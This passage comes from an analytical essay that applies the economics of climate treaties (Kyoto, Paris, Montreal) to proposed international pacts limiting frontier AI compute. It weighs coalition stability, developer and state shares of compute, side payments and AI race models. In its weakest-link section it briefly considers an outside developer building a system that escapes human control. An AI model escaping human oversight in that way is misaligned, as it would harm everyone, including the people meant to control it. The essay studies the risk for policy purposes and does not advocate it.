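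Russia used its bargaining position well. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it. The minimum participation rule protected the early members from acting alone, but it also gave a great deal of bargaining power to the last country they needed.

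Russia also gave up very little. Its industry had collapsed after 1990, so its emissions were already far below its target. It could raise its emissions and still comply, and it had spare allowances to sell.

Kyoto's penalties were weak for a country with a demanding target. A party that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30%, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But the parties still had to negotiate the next period's targets, and a country could decline to accept one or leave the agreement.

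Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions by 6%, but they rose substantially. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the protocol's first commitment period, and Canada faced no penalty.

More than a decade earlier, Barrett had criticised Kyoto's negotiators for giving too much attention to targets and too little to participation and enforcement. His argument closely fits the Canadian case, because a penalty for cheating achieves little if a country can leave the treaty without penalty. But a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can credibly do is behave like an outsider.

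Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but took no target for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The countries with targets produced only about a seventh of the world's emissions. Their amended commitments entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. Kyoto's early coalition lasted for two rounds, but no large developing country joined it.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

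The industrialised countries as a group met their first Kyoto target comfortably, but the collapse of Soviet industry accounts for much of that. A fair test has to compare a country's emissions with what they would have been without a target. That is hard because governments that expected cuts to be easy were more likely to accept a target.

In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr got around this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a Kyoto target. Governments that like joining treaties tend to join both, and court membership itself should not affect carbon dioxide emissions. They estimated that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%.

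However, the carbon footprints of countries with targets did not fall. A footprint counts the emissions from making everything a country consumes, including its imports, and more of these countries' footprints now came from imports. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on global emissions, which would mean that leakage had cancelled all the cuts.

Their result depends on court membership having no other link to emissions, which is doubtful because members differ from non-members in many ways that could affect energy use. In 2017, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used a different method. They compared each of several large emitters that had targets with a weighted average of countries that had none, choosing the weights so that the average's emissions followed the same path as the emitter's before Kyoto. They found little evidence that the countries with targets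 emitted less than their comparison averages afterward.

The two studies disagree about domestic emissions, but neither suggests that Kyoto made much difference to the climate. The theory fits Kyoto reasonably well, since countries with little to lose joined, the largest emitter stayed out, and a member facing a large bill left.

### Paris has nearly everyone and no penalties

The Paris negotiators gave up bargaining over targets. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. The treaty requires parties to have a pledge and report on it, but not to meet it. The compliance committee has no power to punish parties.

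Countries joined quickly on these terms. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. It met that threshold and took effect in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. Almost every state eventually joined.

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) records a second notification of withdrawal on 27 January 2025, which took effect a year later. According to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, no other country has left.

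In February 2026 the American government gave notice that it would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the convention can belong to Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris. American lawmakers and governors at the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026 promised a return to Paris "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

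When the United States, the second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement, the other members did not dissolve it, although Chander and Tulkens's threat would require them to, and no chain of departures began. This is weak evidence against either theory because both concern treaties that are costly to keep. A government that dislikes its Paris pledge can miss it and remain a member, so it has little reason to follow the United States out.

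American emissions illustrate how little membership in the Paris Agreement required. The United States was still legally a party throughout 2025. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, far more than any other country's, according to RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026).

### The emissions gap after ten years of Paris

Each year, UNEP compares countries' pledges with the treaty's temperature goals. Its October 2026 report states that a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C is now unavoidable. To bring warming back to that level by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that their new pledges, if all kept, would achieve a cut of 11–15%. About a third of countries had submitted no new pledge.

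The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes. UNEP's executive summary, which the website Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also reports that over the past decade emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes in 124.

Warming by 2100 is projected to reach 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges and the same 2.8°C under current policies. The projection under the pledges rose partly because the American pledge no longer counted towards the total once the United States left the agreement. UNEP had expected the withdrawal to add about 0.1°C, and it also revised its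 figures for past emissions upwards.

Paris may still have had an effect. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. In 2025, UNEP credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering projected warming, Carbon Brief reported. But the slowdown coincided with a boom in solar and wind power that exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts. Paris may have helped cause that boom, through national targets and the signal they sent to investors, but cheap solar panels might have spread almost as fast without it.

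Researchers can't measure the effect of the Paris agreement with the methods they applied to Kyoto. Those methods require a group of similar countries outside the treaty, and almost every country joined Paris at about the same time.

The annual talks have not closed the gap either. The meeting in Turkey ended without an overall agreement because the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a global target for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Smaller groups are still forming inside a nearly universal treaty because the full membership cannot agree on anything stronger.

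### Why membership is a poor measure

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from adoption to entry into force | Under 16 months | Over 7 years | Under 11 months |
| Parties, December 2026 | 198 | 192 | 194 |
| Who must meet a limit | All parties, developing countries later | Industrialised countries only, until 2020 | Nobody |
| Who has left | Nobody | Canada | United States, twice |
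| Likely effect | Large after the first few years | Small, perhaps none worldwide | Unknown |

The three treaties have almost the same number of parties, so membership is a poor measure of what each achieved. Barrett explains how a treaty can attract every country even when every government behaves selfishly. If countries negotiate by consensus, they may settle on terms so mild that nobody wants to leave. They are still free riding as members, because each does far less than would be best for the group.

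A good record of compliance can mislead in the same way. States nearly always comply with their environmental treaties. Some legal scholars infer from this that penalties are unnecessary, while political scientists have replied that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Paris set mild terms, and so did Kyoto for Russia, which complied in full without having to cut emissions.

A better measure would be how much the treaty reduced members' emissions, minus any leakage to outsiders. That requires estimating what members would have emitted without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

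There are also very few cases. Harstad counts Kyoto and Paris as the only two global climate agreements and says two data points are too few to learn much from. Montreal adds a third case, but it differs from Kyoto in almost every way that might matter. It had a trade penalty, a fund, fewer producers, cheaper substitutes and a far better bargain for the United States. Any one of these could explain why Montreal did better, or all of them may have been necessary. Governments also chose the terms to suit the problem. Barrett doubts that Montreal's trade penalty could simply be copied for the climate, because making almost any product emits greenhouse gases and it is virtually impossible to work out how much was emitted in making each import.

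The cases still rule out some strong claims. Under Montreal, a limited group accepted binding cuts first and everyone else joined later, so stable coalitions are not always limited to three members. Kyoto shows that other countries do not automatically follow when rich countries go first. Both treaties bound rich countries before poor ones, so that order cannot explain why Montreal grew and Kyoto shrank.

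The share of frontier training that a compute pact covers would be a better guide to its effect than the number of countries that sign it. But even a pact that the United States and China both signed would restrain almost nothing if it set the cap above any training run their companies were planning.

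## What changes when the players are few and unequal

In the standard model a stable coalition has at most three members, however many players share the problem. Three out of four players are nearly everyone, while three out of a hundred are almost nobody. Setting b²/c to 1 gives these totals:

| Players | Total payoff, no pact | Three sign | All sign | Share of the possible gain that three secure |
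|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 32 | 67% |
| 10 | 95 | 143 | 500 | 12% |
| 100 | 9,950 | 10,538 | 500,000 | 0.12% |

In every row, the three members each abate 3 units instead of 1, which adds 6 units in all. With four players, that is half of the 12 units that full cooperation would add. With a hundred players, full cooperation would add 9,900.

A small group still has a free-rider problem. If three of four players sign, each member earns 5.5 and the outsider earns 9.5. If the outsider joined, all four would earn 8, so it stays out. Each member would gain 2.5 if it joined, so together they could easily compensate it for losing 1.5. But each member could then demand the same treatment, because it too would earn 9.5 as the only outsider. Giving all four players 9.5 would take 38, but a pact among all four earns only 32 in total.

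Economists call a coalition potentially internally stable if it earns enough to give every member what that member would get by leaving. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) apply this test to unequal countries that can pay one another. In the standard model, any coalition of four or more equal players fails the test.

A VoxEU column on later work by Osmani and Tol reports that two agreements achieve noticeably more than one when there are few players, but little more when there are many. The standard model gives the same result. Among six players, one coalition of three achieves 32% of the possible gain and two coalitions of three achieve 64%, with no member better off leaving or switching sides. Among a hundred players, the second coalition raises the share only from 0.12% to 0.24%. Two parallel pacts might therefore still be worth having if American and Chinese developers could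 not sign the same one.

These percentages assume that every player who benefits from restraint also has frontier development to restrain, but most countries have no frontier developer. Suppose ten players benefit but only three have development to restrain. A pact among those three secures 40% of the possible gain instead of 100%, because they ignore the benefit to the other seven.

### How many companies

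*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The group is slightly larger when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranking is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

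If only three companies mattered, a pact of three would be complete. With five, it would secure 45% of the possible gain.

Many more companies, most of them Chinese, trail the leaders. Gul counts dozens that produce competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Newcomers can gain users quickly. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

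Heavy use doesn't put a company at the frontier, though. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated three to six. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests the real gap may be widening.

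Whether these followers count as players depends on where the pact sets its cap. A cap at today's frontier does not constrain a company seven months behind until it catches up, so the company has no reason to refuse before then.

Unlike a closed developer, an open-weight developer that stays out of a pact adds more than one outsider, because anyone can download and run its model and nobody can recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of these models four months behind the closed frontier in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

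### How many states

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries.

China's share of AI compute is small enough that one American company can nearly match it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

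AI chips can be in a different country from the companies that own or use them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute. Its *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, and that Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China. A pact therefore has to specify whether a state is responsible for the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. If the American government were responsible for all three, it could probably reach more than 72% of the world's AI compute.

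If we count states rather than companies, dozens of Chinese developers become one player, because a single Chinese law can bind them all, and the leading American developers become another. That leaves two large players and a scattered group of much smaller ones. In the standard model, two equal players with no others in the world both prefer to keep their pact, so there is no free-rider problem. Each government is then responsible for making its own companies comply.

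The number of states that matter also looks fairly steady. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will hold around 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%.

### A cap lets the followers catch up

The number of companies is less steady, because training a model of any given quality keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more from the same budget. A large developer reaches a given capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the large developer has more advanced capabilities.

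The two effects explain a pattern in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds up to 2028. The number above any fixed threshold rises faster and faster, but the number trained with at least about a third of the largest model's compute stays at roughly seven a year. About 15 come within a factor of ten of the largest model, and 21 or 22 within a factor of thirty. The forecast's ranges are wide, and it counts models rather than developers, so the number of companies may be smaller.

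The number of companies near the frontier stays around seven only because the leaders keep increasing their compute, which a binding cap would prevent. If the followers' training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has for frontier training runs since 2020, a developer at a tenth of the cap would reach it in about 17 months, and one at a thirtieth in a little over two years. The seven companies near the frontier could become 15 and then more than 20. A coalition of three secures 24% of the possible gain among seven players, 5% among 15 and less than 3% among 22.

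Followers with less money would probably grow more slowly than that. Still, a company pact that looks nearly complete when signed could cover only a small minority of the relevant companies two or three years later. A pact among states is much less likely to lose coverage this way, as long as the new companies come from states that have already signed.

### When one player cares more

The players in the standard model are identical, which the United States, China and everyone else plainly are not. Suppose there are four players with the same costs (c = 1). One large player values each unit of abatement at 2, and three small ones value it at 1. As before, members of a pact choose the abatement that maximises their combined payoff. Before any payments, they earn:

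| Who signs | Large player | Each small member | Each small outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | – | 4.5 |
| Large player and one small | 11.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Large player and two small | 18 | 5 | 12.5 |
| All four | 27.5 | 7.5 | – |

In the pact between the large player and one small one, each abates 3 units, because together they value a unit at 3. This is far more than the small player would choose alone, so it earns 3.5 inside the pact and would earn 4.5 outside. It leaves, and the pact fails. But the large player gains 3.5 from the pact compared with no pact, so if it pays the small one anything from 1 to 3.5, neither is worse off for joining.

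The large player can do even better by paying two small players to join. Each small player earns 5 in the pact but would earn 7.5 by leaving, so each needs a payment of 2.5 to stay. After those payments, the large player keeps 13. It would earn only 12 if it left and the two small players continued together, so it stays too. This pact includes three of the four players and secures two-thirds of the possible gain. Without payments, no pact that includes the large player is stable.

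A pact of all four players would not earn enough to keep every member in. Each of the three small players would need 5 to stay, which would leave the large player with 12.5, less than the 20 it could earn outside.

So only some kinds of inequality can help. Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*, found that inequality makes little difference to the scope of cooperation if countries cannot pay each other, or if they differ only in the cost of abatement. When countries differ in how much the damage hurts them, payments can buy more cooperation, and this effect grows with the difference.

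Pavlova and de Zeeuw let countries differ both in how much they gain from emitting and in how much the damage hurts them. They found that large coalitions can be stable without payments, but only if they include members that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from the damage. Such countries hardly contribute, so including them adds little.

This is awkward for AI because people can measure inequality in computing power, but payments depend on differences in how much governments fear the effects of unrestrained development, and nobody has good figures for that. Even a modest gap can cause trouble. If two players have equal costs and divide the work as in the example, their pact holds without payments only if one values restraint at no more than about 1.4 times what the other does. Beyond that, the less worried player loses by signing. An agreement between the United States and China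 could fail this way even if both governments wanted less risk.

### What one developer could pay another

A 2026 deal gives some idea of what a competitor's computing power costs. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2025. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute SpaceXAI had been using.

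So a developer will give up a large part of its capacity to a rival for a high enough price. But the deal placed no limit on either company. It moved chips from a trailing developer to a leading one, and SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. If such a payment were part of a compute pact, the buyer would have to keep the chips out of AI development, and the seller would have to accept a limit on new chips.

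Paying Chinese developers to accept a compute limit could cost far more than replacing their current revenue. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. CAISI gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, but also reports that investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue. Those investors are paying for future growth, which a compute limit would restrict, so matching Z.ai's current income wouldn't come close to compensating them.

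Paying companies one at a time has another weakness. If a developer a few months behind the frontier could earn billions by agreeing to stay behind, more companies would try to reach that position, and China's crowded industry suggests that plenty could. Paying a government to bind all its companies avoids this, because new companies don't add new claims.

Chips are the obvious incentive for one government to offer another. The United States restricts their sale to China and could relax the restrictions if China signed. This would increase China's computing power under a pact meant to limit it, so the parties would have to confine the extra chips to serving customers and be able to check that. China might also decline the chips. Egypt Independent reported that Beijing held back permission to import Nvidia's H200 after President Trump approved its export. By then, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia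 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

A large player can persuade a smaller one to join by offering it a lighter limit instead of a payment. In the four-player example, if the large player abates 3 units and asks its small partner for only 2.4, the small player earns slightly more than the 4.5 it would get outside the coalition. The large player earns 10.3, almost as much as the 10.5 it could keep by paying that partner to abate the full 3 units. For a compute pact, this might mean letting the follower keep increasing its compute for a year or two while the leader's stays fixed, much as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years. This may be harder to defend than a payment, because the leader's voters and investors would see their government allowing a rival to catch up.

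Countries with no frontier developer could also pay a reluctant member of a compute pact, since they would benefit from a limit and have no training runs of their own to give up. They could pay through a fund like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, though each contributor would be tempted to leave the paying to the others.

### A pact without the United States or China

In the four-player example, no single player is essential, because every player can abate at the same cost. Three small players could raise the total payoff to 39.5 without the large one, almost as high as the 40.5 that the large player and two small ones achieve. In AI, by contrast, only a party with frontier developers can give up frontier training.

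A coalition without the United States would include at most 28% of the world's AI compute and none of the companies that have led the field since 2023, so a cap at the frontier would not constrain its members for some time. A lower cap could slow the spread of powerful models if China signed, since Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the one Epoch AI rates highest for cyber capabilities. The most capable models would keep improving.

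A coalition without China would limit the frontier, but perhaps not for long. If American developers stopped today and Chinese developers kept up their pace, China would reach the American level in about seven months and then pass it. Progress at the frontier would be delayed by about that long, or by four to 14 months using Epoch AI's range for the gap.

It might be longer, because Chinese developers have relied partly on the leaders' models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to reach as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. With no new American models to learn from and a tenth of the world's compute, Chinese progress could slow considerably. But Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so it would be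 risky to assume it would stop.

The remaining states matter less as members. Together they have about 18% of the compute, and none has produced a frontier model since 2023. Taiwan's cooperation would still help the members put pressure on outsiders, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A minimum participation rule could ensure that both large states join, but one based on shares of compute would work badly. Montreal's two-thirds threshold, applied to compute instead of consumption, would let the United States bring the pact into force alone. To make China's signature necessary, the threshold would have to be above 90%, since all states except China together have about that much. But the United States and China together have only about 82%, so they would also need several smaller states, which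 could hold out for concessions as Russia did over Kyoto. It would be simpler for the treaty to name the United States and China as required parties. Only those two states would then have the kind of bargaining power Russia had.

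## Whether AI restraint is the same kind of public good as emission cuts

In the standard model, each member's restraint adds to the total benefit, so even three members out of a hundred achieve something. This is roughly true for carbon dioxide, but it may be badly wrong for AI, because one developer outside the pact could build a system that escapes human control and harms everyone, including the pact's members.

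### Goods that add up and goods that one party can spoil

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. Anomaly's 2009 review of the book explains three of the types. Slowing climate change depends on the aggregate effort of many countries, so Monaco can stay out without doing much harm. Diverting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one capable country can do it for everybody. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because other countries' vaccination campaigns cannot eradicate the virus if one country lets it circulate.

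An article by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applies Barrett's scheme to AI and lists two more of his types of public good. Coordination goods, such as a common standard for measuring time, need little enforcement once enough countries have adopted them. Mutual restraint means that countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts puts part of the AI problem under mutual restraint, because states would have to refrain from seizing the benefits of superintelligent AI for themselves. It treats the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort. One team's solution could serve everyone, but only if every developer used it.

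Barrett considers mutual restraint hard to enforce but sees no need for countries to share its costs. The second view fits AI poorly because a company that stops its largest training runs gives up future revenue, whereas a country saves money by not testing a bomb.

A compute limit is a form of mutual restraint, but that label doesn't reveal how much a partial pact would achieve. Suppose there are five developers, and any that signs stops completely. The chance of catastrophe then depends on how many are still racing and on how their risks are related:

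| Developers still racing | Separate risks of 20% each | Separate risks of 90% each | One shared risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 99.99% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, a pact that removes the risk from three of them cuts the total risk from 67% to 36%. A partial pact therefore brings a real benefit, much as it does with emissions. But each new member lowers the total risk by more than the one before, from 8 percentage points for the first to 20 for the fifth.

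If each of the five developers would almost certainly cause the catastrophe by racing, signing up four of them barely reduces the risk, and nearly all the benefit comes when the fifth signs. The same is true if all five rely on a method that may have a hidden flaw, because one racing developer is enough to cause the catastrophe if the method is unsafe, and none will if it is safe. Frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so at least part of the risk is probably shared.

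A partial pact could still gain time if outsiders develop AI more slowly than members. Some harms from AI also add up. For example, if fewer companies release powerful hacking tools, there should be fewer attacks. The weakest-link problem applies mainly to a catastrophe that a single system could cause.

### When a developer would hold back if its rival did

Suppose two equal developers are approaching a very powerful system. If both hold back until they can build it safely, they share the lead, which is worth 0.5 to each. If one races alone, it wins everything, worth 1, unless it causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is p, so racing alone is worth 1 − p. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. One developer's payoffs are:

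| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − p | (1 − p)/2 |

If p = 0.3 and the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.7 and holding back only 0.5, so the developer races. Its rival reasons the same way, and each ends up with 0.35. This is the free-rider problem again, in the form game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

At p = 0.7, racing alone is worth only 0.3, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it. Whenever p is above 0.5, the two developers have an assurance problem, often called a stag hunt, in which each is willing to hold back but needs to know that the other will.

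Racing does not disappear above the cut-off. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth (1 − p)/2, which is more than 0 unless catastrophe is certain. So two developers who both consider the race extremely dangerous can still be stuck in it. How much trust they need depends on p:

| Chance of catastrophe, p | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
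|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | No amount is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% |

Each developer acts on its own estimate of p, so the less worried one can make the pact fail. If one puts p at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, the second will race whatever the first does, so the first will race too. Even if both privately believe 0.7, they will race if each thinks the other believes 0.3. In that case, sharing their evidence could help more than a penalty.

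The cut-off of 0.5 comes from the chosen payoffs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a more general condition for two rival blocs that already have an agreement. If W is the value of winning compared with the value of keeping the agreement, and q is the chance that the first to break it wins the race, the agreement is stable when

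W × (1 − p) × q < 1

The two-developer example sets the value of dominance (W) at 2 and the chance of winning (q) at 1. Aarne and Petrie think states would value dominance less than that, and suggest a W of at most 1.5 and a chance of catastrophe (p) of at least 0.1. With those figures, a bloc gains by breaking the agreement only if it is at least 74% sure of winning. A 10% chance of catastrophe could then be enough to sustain restraint, instead of the 50% needed in the example.

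Aarne and Petrie find some support for the 10% in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. But they acknowledge that the result depends heavily on W. At W = 2, p must be about a third to offset the greater temptation. Nobody has measured how much the American or Chinese government would value dominance in AI.

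They also concede that losing to a rival is probably better than extinction. This can remove racing as an equilibrium, so each side has less need of a treaty if it is less afraid of the other winning. Suppose losing safely is worth 0.4, one developer racing alone has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and two racing each other have an 80% chance because they hurry. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 0.16 and joining the race 0.14, so a developer does better to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

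Public statements by people at AI companies fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 call for tools to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and they blamed competitive pressure, which exists in both problems. The two differ in whether a company would still race if all its rivals had stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing was in everyone's interest, which sounds more like a stag hunt, but a company that planned to free ride would have reason to say the same.

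### Whether outsiders speed up or ease off

Even where each party's restraint adds to the total, leakage can cancel part of it. When members of a climate treaty burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and outsiders burn more. Factories can also move abroad, and outsiders can cut less because members are cutting more. In Osmani and Tol's ten-country example, this last effect alone cancels about four-fifths of the extra cuts by a coalition of five.

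The first two routes have close counterparts in AI. Chips that members no longer buy become cheaper and easier for outsiders to get, and researchers and investors can move to companies that are still racing. The third route works differently in AI because outsiders are competing for a prize. If the leaders stop, an outsider that had no hope of winning may decide it now has a chance, but one that was racing only because it feared the leaders may slow down.

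*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

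If a pact stops the leaders from advancing, an outsider can catch up. That could bring a new competitor into the race if the outsider is moderately hostile or very weak, but it could make a bitter rival just behind the leaders more careful. China is about seven months behind, so which effect to expect depends largely on how hostile the US and Chinese governments are to each other, and that could change faster than the gap.

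The newsletter article *America First* observes that the fear of being overtaken is the main reason for thinking the United States cannot slow down without China. Leakage could also work in reverse, with outsiders slowing down because they have fewer of the leaders' models to learn from. Emission cuts have no close equivalent, though clean technology can spread from members to outsiders in a similar way.

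### Races in which safety costs speed

In the table of five developers, a company's chance of causing a catastrophe stays the same when others stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which that chance depends on the competition. Each of n teams has a level of skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

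If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. Teams therefore don't mind who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

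s = μ/(en)

Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises when skill matters more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own skill and where everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
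| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

If three of the five teams signed a pact and stopped, the risk would drop sharply in every case, though any remaining team could still cause the disaster alone. With four gone, the last would have nobody to beat and would take every precaution. (There is an exception. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is more likely to be highly skilled and able to afford precautions.)

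This result is much better for a partial pact than the weakest-link table suggests, because the model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. A pact that removes outsiders' competitors helps a lot if outsiders are dangerous because they are in a hurry. But if the danger is that nobody knows how to control such a system, removing the time pressure gives outsiders longer to find out how and does not make the system safe.

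Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two states but add luck. The state with the higher score is more likely to win but no longer certain to. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. When it is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness.

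How much luck matters also changes the effect of openness. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut more corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is safer for both states to know each other's positions than for each to know only its own, unless decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a skill scale from 0 to 1.44 gives about a 65% chance of victory. A compute pact would probably require members to disclose their chips and training runs, so it could make a race safer if small leads matter little, but more dangerous if they largely determine the winner.

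A false belief about a rival can do more harm than an accurate one. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. An AI pact would relieve the pressure on outsiders only if they believed its members had really stopped.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then chooses less safety, because it bears all the delay from its own caution but controls only part of the danger. If both sides' caution counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own skill, each chooses a little over half as much safety as when only the winner's caution counts. So even a race with a single prize can contain an ordinary free-rider problem. The historical cases illustrate these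 effects but do not test them, and no one has checked either model against data from AI companies.

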